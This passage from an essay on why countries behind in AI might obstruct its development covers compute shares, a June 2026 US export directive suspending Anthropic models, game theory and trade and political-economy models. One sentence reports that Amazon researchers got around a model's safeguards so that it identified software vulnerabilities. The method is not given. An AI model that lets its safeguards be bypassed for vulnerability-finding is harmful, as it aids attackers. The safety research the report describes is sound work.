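# Why Countries Behind in AI Might Slow or Obstruct Its Development

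## Which states are behind in AI, and what they can do about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once required human thought, such as writing programs, translating documents or finding flaws in other software. Frontier AI refers to the most capable systems at any given time, which come from a small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese. These companies train their systems on very large numbers of specialised chips and use the same kind of chips to run them for customers. The industry calls this computing power "compute". A country with little compute of its own can still use AI, but mostly on terms that foreign companies and their governments set.

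Most governments have responded to being behind in AI by trying to catch up or buy access to the technology. A state that expects AI to leave it poorer or weaker than its rivals could also, at least in principle, try to slow the technology down. Whether that could ever be sensible depends first on the state's current position in AI.

### How AI capability is divided

Compute is the easiest part to count. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and a little under a fifth everywhere else. The American share is growing. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026), reporting on the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gave it as 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent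 of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models, partly because US export controls keep the best ones out.

AI compute is more concentrated by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as a unit of compute, into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart of Epoch data, gives the European Union a share of less than 5 percent.

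China is much closer on the models themselves. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts forty notable American models in 2024, against fifteen Chinese and three European ones. By March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on the AI Index. The 2.7-point figure comes from a public leaderboard of chatbots, so it is a poor guide to skill at hacking or scientific research, and it predates the American releases of June 2026.

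The site also reports that private investment in AI during 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state money, so the real gap in investment is probably smaller than 23 to 1. But Epoch finds that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is only about a tenth that of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four kinds of non-leading state

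The United States leads on nearly every one of these measures. Every other country is behind in its own way, and its choices depend less on the size of the gap than on what it has that the United States wants or fears.

China is second in AI and the only trailing state that builds near-frontier models on a large scale. Segal notes that it trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers. Its weak point is hardware. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Chinese laboratories have partly caught up commercially by publishing strong models for anyone to download. Leicht (2025, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*) interprets this as an attempt to undercut American market share.

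A few much smaller economies hold chokepoints, meaning stages of the supply chain that few suppliers control and that nobody can replace quickly. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply machines, memory and materials that chipmakers cannot easily get elsewhere. But *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) cautions that having a firm headquartered in a country, or the activity located there, is not enough to establish that the government controls the activity. The report divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and counts these two kinds of link separately. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine elements, but only one is located in the country. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while four are located in Vietnam.

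The EU as a whole, the United Kingdom, India and Canada are rich or large adopters. They offer customers, skilled people and diplomatic weight, and they would lose a good deal without frontier AI. Germany, France and Japan once led in scientific supercomputing but now play what Epoch AI calls marginal roles in AI clusters. The categories overlap, since the Netherlands belongs to the EU and Japan is both a chokepoint holder and a large market. Leicht argues that middle powers in general control neither the chips nor the finished models, so their access depends on another country's trade policy.

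Most countries have little leverage. Leicht singles out low-income states, and adds that their usual path to higher incomes, moving workers into skilled digital services, leads into the sectors AI is likely to disrupt most.

Russia is hard to classify this way. MUFG's chart counts its compute in an "other" category, which totals 5 percent for all remaining countries, and Segal does not mention it among the middle AI powers. It holds no chokepoint in AI chips comparable to Taiwan's. Russia therefore has little leverage from what it can offer or withhold. But its nuclear arsenal and experienced cyber forces let it do far more damage than its place in the industry would suggest.

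### The June 2026 access cut-off

In June 2026, a US government directive tested other countries' dependence on American models. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of computer security partners. Three days later, the company received the export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its older models stayed available.

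The government's order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government never published the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that its most likely basis was a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but there was no precedent for one that covered every foreigner.

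The US government restored access in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June it approved Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access to Mythos for its other partners, including foreign ones. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, as conditions of the release, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

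OpenAI's case was different, although commentators often conflate the two. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) announced that the company was limiting its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The limit kept out most Americans as well as most foreigners, and was not an export order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, goes further, stating that the government barred a public release and later lifted the restriction. The difference between a request and a ban may matter little in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that followed in August, which the administration reportedly finalised and kept secret, as voluntary in name only.

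The episode was short but awkward for foreign governments. Less than two weeks before the directive, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and they lost access along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The stated reason for the directive was security, and nothing in the published record suggests that Washington meant to hurt its allies' economies. But a government planning to run its hospitals or tax office on American models still has reason to worry, because the interruption would be the same whatever the motive.

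### What a non-leading state can do

A state in this position has five broad responses, and it can combine several of them.

A country behind in AI can **join**, by buying and adopting foreign AI, building its own, or pooling money with others to do so. It can **stand aside**, neither promoting nor resisting AI and letting firms and citizens use what they like. It can **bargain**, offering supplies, market access or diplomatic support in return for guaranteed access to AI, a share of the income or some restraint by the leading state. It can **refuse** AI at home, by banning or tightly limiting its use. Or it can **obstruct** AI abroad, by means ranging from withholding supplies to using force.

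How much a state gains by joining depends partly on technology it does not control. Winter-Levy and his colleagues point to the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and the cheap or freely downloadable ones. If the premium is small, a country can live comfortably on free models, and a cut-off like that of June 2026 is a nuisance. In what they call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large, and the leader has both the means and the incentive to ration its best systems. Their advice for that case is mostly to gain bargaining power by holding something the United States needs.

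Refusing to use AI is different from obstructing its development, though people who dislike AI may favour both. A country that bans AI in its own offices gives up whatever productivity AI would have brought, while the laboratories in California carry on much as before. Obstruction aims to change what happens in those laboratories, and a country can attempt it while adopting AI at full speed at home. The United States already does this to China. Its export controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, and Epoch judges that they cap Huawei's most important means of improving its chips, while American companies build as fast as they can. Refusal amounts to obstruction only where the refusing market is so large that its closure reduces the money available for development.

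Governments that want to delay AI also differ in their motives. One may want time or compensation because it expects AI to hurt its exporters or its tax base. Another may fear what a rival's army or intelligence service would do with better AI, up to gaining a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. A third may fear that developers will lose control of their systems, in which case the harm would cross borders. All three could sign the same treaty limiting the size of new AI systems, and each could use the others' arguments in public, but different things would persuade them to drop the demand. Money or guaranteed access might satisfy the first government. The second would want proof that its rival was held back too, and would probably be content to pull ahead itself. Only good evidence that the systems are controllable could settle the third government's worry.

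### Payoffs, best responses and threats

Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so much of the argument about obstruction uses game theory, the mathematical study of such situations. A *payoff* is how good an outcome is for one player, all things considered. In the table below, a non-leading state chooses between joining and obstructing, and the leading state chooses between sharing its best AI and restricting it. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists the non-leading state's payoff first.

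| | Leading state shares | Leading state restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-leading state joins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Non-leading state obstructs** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given the other player's choice. If the leading state shares, the other state's best response is to join (3 rather than 2). If the leading state restricts, joining would leave the other state with older models, so its best response is to obstruct (2 rather than 1). The leading state does better by restricting in either case. It prefers to keep its best systems to itself while a cooperative partner keeps buying the older ones, and it has even less reason to share with a state that is working against it.

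An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice. This table has one, at the bottom right, where the leading state restricts and the other obstructs. Each state gets 2 there, although each would get 3 at the top left.

The result changes if the leading state must move first and the other state sees that move before responding. The non-leading state can then threaten to obstruct if it loses access. This is a *credible threat*, meaning one that the state would still want to carry out when the time came, because obstructing would then give it a payoff of 2 and joining only 1. A leading state that understands this expects a payoff of 3 from sharing and 2 from restricting, so it shares, and the other state doesn't obstruct.

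But suppose the leading state can punish obstruction hard enough to reduce the other state's payoff in the bottom right cell to 0. Once restricted, the non-leading state would then rather accept older models than fight, so its threat to obstruct is not credible. The leading state restricts access and gets its payoff of 4. Most countries without a chokepoint or a large market are probably in this position. Even a credible threat protects a state only if the leader cannot share access first and cut it off once the state depends on it. Lutnick's terms of 30 June left Washington free to do that.

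## How a country can end up poorer or weaker when others advance in AI

To put real payoffs in that table, a government would have to estimate how much it stands to lose from AI progress abroad. Progress abroad usually helps. When another country invents a better medicine or a cheaper solar panel, everyone who buys it gains. But economists have found ways in which a whole country can end up worse off. Its exports can lose value, its cheap labour can stop being an advantage, and the profits and tax revenue from a new technology can go to other countries.

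### Progress abroad in a country's own exports

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If its export prices halve and nothing else changes, it has to export twice as much to buy the same imports, so it is poorer even though its workers produce as much as before.

In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004), the American economist Paul Samuelson showed that one country's inventions can permanently lower another's income. He was answering colleagues who argued that a nation's gains from trade must exceed its losses. His example has two countries, the United States with 100 workers and China with 1,000, and two unnamed goods, which are called software and clothing here. An American worker can make 2 units of software or 0.5 units of clothing, and a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of software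 or 0.2 units of clothing. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the quantities of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

Without trade, each country puts half its workers into each good. The United States makes 100 units of software and 25 of clothing, which gives a real income of 50, or 0.5 per head. China makes 25 units of software and 100 of clothing, so its income is also 50, but that is only 0.05 per head. Once they trade, the United States makes only software (200 units) and China only clothing (200 units). They swap 100 units of software for 100 of clothing, so each country consumes 100 units of each good and income per head doubles in both.

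Suppose Chinese workers then become four times as productive at making clothing, which China already exports. Clothing output rises to 800 units and its price falls to a quarter of what it was. The United States now gets 400 units of clothing for the same 100 units of software. Because imports cost less, American income per head doubles again, to 2.0, even though Americans have invented nothing.

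But suppose Chinese workers improve at software instead, and each now produces 0.8 units rather than 0.05. Making one unit of clothing then means giving up four units of software in either country, so neither gains from trade. The United States goes back to making both goods for itself, and its income per head falls to 0.5.

| | US income per head | Chinese income per head | Both countries' total income |
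|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 | 200 |
| China improves at clothing | 2.0 | 0.2 | 400 |
| China improves at software | 0.5 | 0.2 | 250 |

In the last row, the two countries together are richer than they were under free trade before the invention, because China has gained 100 and the United States has lost 50. China could compensate the United States in full and still be better off, but nothing in the market requires it to.

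Samuelson calls this example overdramatic because it eliminates all trade. In an appendix, he adds a third good that both countries make at first, and assumes that Chinese productivity in that good only doubles. The United States stops making it and buys it from China. Trade grows, but American income still falls by about 21 percent.

The United States is the loser in Samuelson's example, but the same reasoning applies to any country. A country that lives by exporting programming, bookkeeping or translation becomes poorer when an American laboratory releases a system that does this work cheaply. The same release makes a country richer if it exports coffee or machine tools and buys its software abroad. Much of the disagreement over who loses from AI is about which countries are in which position, and a large economy will have industries in both.

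The mathematician Ralph Gomory and the economist William Baumol reached a similar result in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000) for industries in which large producers have lower costs than small ones. An early lead in such an industry tends to last, and a government can sometimes secure one by investing in the industry. According to the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade*, the record of a 2006 conference, they found some zones in which a trading partner's progress benefits both countries and zones of conflict in which one country's progress comes at the other's expense. Gomory and Baumol expected conflict mainly between countries at a similar stage of development. By that reasoning, rich countries with their own software, drug and engineering companies have more to fear from American AI than poor countries that never competed in those fields.

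It is unclear how often such losses happen in practice. At the same conference, the economist Phillip Swagel accepted Samuelson's theory but argued that China's rise had been good for Americans, who paid less for manufactured goods. Samuelson himself did not recommend trade protection. He wrote that a democracy that tries to defend itself against this kind of harm may often end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot".

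### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

For half a century, the usual way for a country to escape poverty was to export what low-wage workers produced. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) examines what happens to a country that relies on these exports when machines can do more of the work.

In their model, rich countries make consumer goods out of capital (*K*), which includes machines, software and the skills of educated workers, and simple labour (*L*). A poor country owns no capital. It sells its labour to the rich ones in the form of stitched clothes or assembled parts. World output is

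*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Labour gets the rest, so the wage is (1 − α)*Y*/*L*. For the poor country this wage is also its terms of trade, because labour is all it sells. Automation raises α, since machines take over tasks that people used to do.

This pushes the wage up by raising total output, but pushes it down by shrinking labour's share of that output. In a world with 3 units of capital per worker, an increase in α from 0.4 to 0.5 raises output per worker by about 12 percent, from 1.55 to 1.73. Labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, and the wage drops by 7 percent, from 0.93 to 0.87. Because wages are the poor country's entire income, its income also falls by 7 percent, while the world as a whole gets richer.

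With 10 units of capital per worker, the same change would raise the wage by about 5 percent, because the extra output would outweigh workers' smaller share of it. Korinek and Stiglitz calculate that a small rise in α lowers wages if capital per worker is below *e*^(1/(1−α)), or about 5.3 when α is 0.4.

Automation also hurts some workers inside rich countries, but governments there can tax the winners and compensate the losers. A poor country's government cannot tax winners who live abroad, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz think entire nations may end up worse off.

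In the simplest version of their model, workers always end up better off in the long run. When machines become more profitable, investors build more of them, and more capital per worker pushes wages back up. This result can fail if the gains go to skilled workers or the owners of scarce land or raw materials, or if machines can replace people entirely.

Exporters of raw materials face the same problem when AI helps their customers use less. Oil exporters are the obvious example, although data centres need a great deal of electricity. Sellers of rare earth metals may do well. Korinek and Stiglitz count China among the likely winners because its economy has moved beyond cheap labour.

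Their paper shows only that such a loss is possible. The AI of 2026 is also much better at office work than at sewing. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), cites estimates that up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 26 percent in low-income countries. Garment workers are probably safe until robots improve. Call centres and outsourced programming are much more exposed, and Leicht's warning about poor countries that hope to grow through digital services applies here.

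### Profits and taxes that collect elsewhere

A leading AI system is very expensive to develop, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little. The companies with the most users also collect the most data for improving their products. Korinek and Stiglitz expect these conditions to produce a few very large firms that serve the whole world and charge well above cost. The countries where these firms are based could become "superstar countries" that take most of the profit.

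How much this costs a buying country depends on the price of the AI service. Suppose a company in Lisbon pays a clerk €40,000 a year, of which the state takes €12,000 in tax, and an American AI service can do the same work for €5,000. The company's profit rises by €35,000, and a 25 percent profit tax brings the state €8,750. The state is €3,250 short until the clerk finds new work. Portugal as a whole comes out ahead as long as the new work is worth more than €5,000 a year, which is a low threshold.

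Now suppose only one firm in the world sells such a service, and it charges €38,000. The Lisbon company still switches, because doing so saves it €2,000. The state collects €500 on that saving instead of the €12,000, and the country breaks even only if the clerk finds a job almost as good as the old one. The technology is the same in both cases, but here nearly all the benefit goes to the seller and the government that taxes it.

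*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a report on an IMF workshop held in December 2025, warns that even in countries that do well out of AI, automation could erode taxes on wages just as governments need to spend more on people who lose their jobs. A country that hosts AI companies can try to replace the lost revenue by taxing their profits, but other countries would need new rules. Korinek and Stiglitz propose an international tax system that lets each country tax digital transactions within its borders. They add that competition authorities in the AI companies' home countries have little incentive to protect foreign customers.

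### How large the gap might be

Cerutti and colleagues estimated the gap between countries using the IMF's model of the world economy. They assume that AI raises American productivity over ten years by 1.5 percent in a cautious scenario and 4.3 percent in an optimistic one. They then scale this gain for each region by its exposure to AI (how many of its jobs AI could affect) and its preparedness (its digital networks, skills and institutions). The main scenarios assume that every region can get the technology. The table shows how much larger each economy would be after ten years than it would be without AI.

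| Region | Optimistic scenario | Cautious scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies (including the UK, Japan and South Korea) | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

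Every region gains, and the gaps are small. Even in the optimistic scenario, the EU's economy shrinks by only about 1 percent relative to the American one over a decade, and the low-income group's by less than 3 percent. Cerutti and colleagues also ran a version in which low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have trouble getting chips and models, which halves their productivity gains. Growth in those countries is then about 1 percentage point lower over the decade, but they still gain.

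If these numbers are right, no government has an economic reason to obstruct AI, but the calculation leaves out most of what could go wrong. It assumes every region gains productivity from the start, which makes an outright loss unlikely. It does not model machines replacing workers, the mechanism that worried Korinek and Stiglitz, and it has no foreign ownership, so profits cannot flow to owners abroad. It does include trade, where the result is mildly reassuring for poorer countries. AI makes American health care, education and other services that are not traded internationally cheaper, and in the model this lowers the value of the dollar against poorer countries' currencies.

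The productivity assumptions are also guesses. Cerutti and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7 percent in ten years, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose median estimate is 6.8 percent. The studies behind those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since.

The IMF's more recent work is more pessimistic about late adopters, though it offers no new global estimates to replace these figures. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models economies that adopt AI at different times. Well-prepared economies invest early and grow immediately. The rest face a higher cost of capital before they gain anything from AI, which slows their growth at first. Che and colleagues expect the divergence to be temporary, though it could last a long time. For Europe,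 *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a paper for a September meeting of EU finance ministers, cites IMF research estimating a productivity gain of around 1 percent over five years.

Some effects are already visible, and the first big winners outside the United States are countries that sell it hardware. According to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026), growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat IMF forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea grew at an annualised rate of 7.5 percent, against a forecast of 1.8. The outlook worsened for energy importers and for low-income countries with little connection to AI, but a war had also raised energy costs, so AI is not the only reason for the gap.

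The IMF's models assume that AI raises productivity somewhat and that economies otherwise behave as they always have. A much more extreme possibility is the subject of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, a researcher at that institute. He considers AI that can do all the work people do, including physical work through robots. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. Davidson writes this as

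*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Under ordinary growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. Under this formula the bigger one pulls away. Take two economies of sizes 60 and 40, and set *k* at 0.001, so that they start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years the larger has 69 percent of their combined output, after fifteen years 86 percent, and after sixteen and a half years 98 percent. Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe a phase that physical limits would end.

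The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would be the larger economy if its countries traded freely with one another. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He considers it plausible that the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, above all for chips, and losing them might temporarily reduce its output to a third of its previous level. But an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover.

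The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that countries that are behind can copy inventions the leader had to pay for, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would make that effort against other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would together outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls. One reader, in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems had replaced the human staff who leak them, so even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest.

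Davidson calls his essay speculative and notes that most economists do not expect even human-level AI to speed up growth very much. There is no good way to estimate the probability of his scenario, but a government that takes it seriously would expect a loss far larger than any in the IMF's table.

### Absolute and relative loss

A country suffers an absolute loss when it ends up poorer than it would have been without AI, as the United States does in Samuelson's software case. It suffers a relative loss when it grows richer but others grow faster. Every region in the IMF's table except the United States suffers a relative loss, because the United States grows faster.

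Most people have little reason to mind a loss that is only relative. Samuelson points out that the American share of world output fell from nearly half in 1945 to between a fifth and a quarter by the early 2000s, while Americans grew much richer. Even extreme inequality between countries might leave everyone comfortable. A later Forethought essay on middle powers mentions a United States with 99 percent of world output and supposes that citizens elsewhere "could be very rich absolutely".

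Even if its citizens can buy more than before, a country can lose out when others grow faster. Some goods, such as mineral deposits, are in fixed supply, and others, such as advanced chips, are scarce for years at a time. If a country's income grows by 3 percent while its rivals' incomes grow by 30 percent, they will outbid it for these goods. Relative size also matters in negotiations, because the larger economy can more easily do without a deal. In Davidson's essay, the leading country can use that advantage to accept only trade that keeps it ahead. The clearest example is military power, because a state's security depends on how strong it is compared with its enemies.

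It also matters whether the country can catch up later. Davidson suggests that a leader might use a temporary advantage to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes, and so make its lead permanent. That prospect is remote, but a state that expects never to recover may be less willing to wait than one that expects to recover in twenty years.

A relative loss of the size in the IMF's table would have little effect in any of these ways. A relative loss probably matters to a state only if it is large, is hard to reverse, or benefits a country that the state has reason to fear. China and Russia therefore have more reason than Denmark to worry when the United States pulls ahead.

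### Why the buyers may do well

The strongest reason to doubt all these losses is that AI may turn out to be cheap. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99 percent. A country that buys AI and sells something else is like the customer country in Samuelson's clothing example, which gets richer when the foreign inventor makes progress. Samuelson also shows that a fourfold rise in output can leave the inventing country poorer if demand for its product hardly grows as the price falls.

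Forethought's essay on middle powers also argues that AI creates little value without other inputs to production, such as factories, manual workers, raw materials, experienced staff, suppliers and trusted brands. Companies that sell general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the benefit, and several AI companies with similar products would undercut one another's prices. Most of the gain would therefore probably go to whoever provides the other inputs, most of which are outside the United States.

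Davidson gives the example of American AI systems that tell workers in existing German factories how to make better robots. If one American company controlled the best AI, it could charge the German manufacturer almost everything the advice was worth. If several competed, the manufacturer might keep most of the gain. Either way, the robots and the knowledge of how to build them would be in Germany. An American ban on such sales would cost the AI companies a large part of their revenue, and Chinese competitors might take the business.

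This argument seems to me persuasive for the next few years and weaker after that.

Manual labour is one of the complementary inputs, and it loses its value if robots can do the work. Davidson himself acknowledges that American companies might use their profits to buy factories abroad, and that they might instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology. The argument also assumes that foreigners can buy the best AI, but they could not for almost three weeks in June 2026.

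### Evidence that would decide between the two

The first thing to watch is the price of the best AI systems available at the time, since older ones become cheap for everybody. If several companies keep offering systems of similar quality at close to what they cost to run, buyers are getting most of the benefit. Rising profit margins at one or two companies would suggest that those companies are keeping more of it, particularly if their systems were also pulling further ahead of the free ones.

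Trade statistics would test the first two kinds of loss more directly. For countries that sell programming, customer support or simple manufactured goods, the relevant figures are export prices and wages. Job losses in one industry would not prove much, because workers can move to other industries. A fall in the country's average income, while incomes rose in the countries that buy its exports, would match what Samuelson and Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Tax receipts would show whether companies' own governments can still tax the savings those companies make by using AI.

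The signs of Davidson's scenario would be growth that speeds up year after year in the leading country, and longer delays before others can copy what it makes. It would also matter where the new factories and robots are, and who owns them. Germany would be in a strong position if it had many robots owned by German firms, but if a company in California owned them, Germany would get only the maintenance jobs and whatever tax it could collect.

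## Why governments block technologies at home

Some governments have kept out technologies that would have made their countries richer. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of railway and Britain had 9,797, while the Russian Empire had 501. Russia's poverty explains part of the gap, but its rulers also distrusted railways and the changes they might bring.

Economists have two main explanations for why governments block technologies at home. A ruler may expect to lose his position if the country adopts the technology, or ordinary people may oppose it because they cannot tell whether they themselves will gain. Both can happen even when everyone understands that the country as a whole would benefit.

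### Rulers who fear losing power

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson conclude that groups that stand to lose political power better explain why technologies are blocked than groups that stand to lose money. The best-known group that lost money is the Luddites, skilled English weavers whose work was taken over by machines. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the Luddites failed to stop the machines, and that most groups like them failed too. A group strong enough to stop a technology could instead let it in and tax the proceeds.

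In their model, a monopolist also rules the country, and a rival has a better technology. The ruler can keep the rival out at a cost *C*. He does so if

(*q* − *s*)*T* + *Π* − *sR* > *C*

where *q* is his chance of staying in power if he blocks the rival and *s* his chance if he does not. *T* is the tax he collects from citizens while in power, *Π* is the profit from his old monopoly, and *R* is the most he could raise by taxing the rival.

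Suppose *T* is 10, *Π* is 2, *R* is 5, *C* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. If letting the rival in leaves the ruler just as safe (*s* = 0.9), the left side is −2.5, so he lets the rival in and taxes it. If letting the rival in cuts his chance of survival to 0.5, the left side is 3.5, so he blocks it. The monopoly profit he would lose by letting the rival in is the same in both cases. The citizens cannot solve this by promising him a pension, because once he is out of power he cannot make them pay it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later be free to break it.

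Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, add citizens who can replace the ruler. A new technology makes citizens richer, so they have less reason to remove him. But it may also enrich his opponents, or stir up unrest in places where he has no troops. His chance of keeping power is ½ + *μ* if he adopts the technology and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks it. (A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.) Here *μ* measures his advantage over challengers, *γ* is how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes, and *α* is the factor by which the technology multiplies output. The ruler compares his chance of survival multiplied by the output he would then be taxing. For a technology that raises output by 10 percent, with *γ* set at 3, the model gives these results:

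| Ruler's position | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he blocks | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (*μ* = 0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| Fairly secure (*μ* = 0.35) | 85% | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| Entrenched (*μ* = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler who is easily replaced has to deliver growth to stay in office. An entrenched ruler can allow the new technology and collect the extra tax without risk. Only a ruler in between has a comfortable position that he could lose by allowing the technology, which gives him a reason to block it. He is also more likely to block it if holding office brings him a large income, such as rents from land, and less likely if the workforce is well educated, because the new industries would then yield more tax.

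The threat of foreign invasion can lead the fairly secure ruler to adopt a technology he would otherwise block. Suppose the country has a 66 percent chance of escaping invasion with the technology and a 60 percent chance without it. His payoff then falls to about 0.62 if he adopts and 0.60 if he blocks, so he adopts.

### Four European empires and their railways

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European elites accepted industry and others fought it. British landowners controlled politics until about 1850 and had a good deal to lose. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected their grain from foreign competition, and their rents fell from the 1870s. Yet they did not try to stop industrialisation. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this was because the House of Lords protected the landowners' position into the twentieth century, while Parliament widened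 the vote only gradually.

In Prussia, the landed nobility, the Junkers, at first opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. After the revolutions of 1848 they allied with the industrialists, and from the 1870s they benefited from tariffs on imported food. They lost economically from industrialisation but had enough power to make others compensate them.

Russia and Austria-Hungary, absolute monarchies with narrow support and largely feudal farming, resisted industrialisation because they feared revolution. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russian officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that trains would let them move around. Austria changed course after the revolution of 1848. Russia did so after defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 showed how vulnerable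 its backwardness had made it. Japan's rulers began to industrialise after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The tsars' fear was reasonable, since industrialisation brought unrest to Russian cities, followed by the revolution of 1905.

This history fits the model well, but hindsight may explain some of the fit. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative, and they have no independent measure of how secure each elite was. Without one, it is easy to conclude that an elite felt secure because it did not resist. Tucker complains in a blog post, *Leave it to losers* (2013), that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once", with political losers deciding the outcome in some accounts and revolution in others. The evidence for the effect of outside threats is stronger, because policy in Russia and Japan changed soon after a visible shock, but a handful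 of countries cannot show how often a threat has this effect.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

A democracy can reject a beneficial change even if nobody fears losing power. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how, and their example works with 100 voters. Forty of them know that a reform will bring them one unit of income each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain one unit and forty will lose one, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each of the sixty therefore expects

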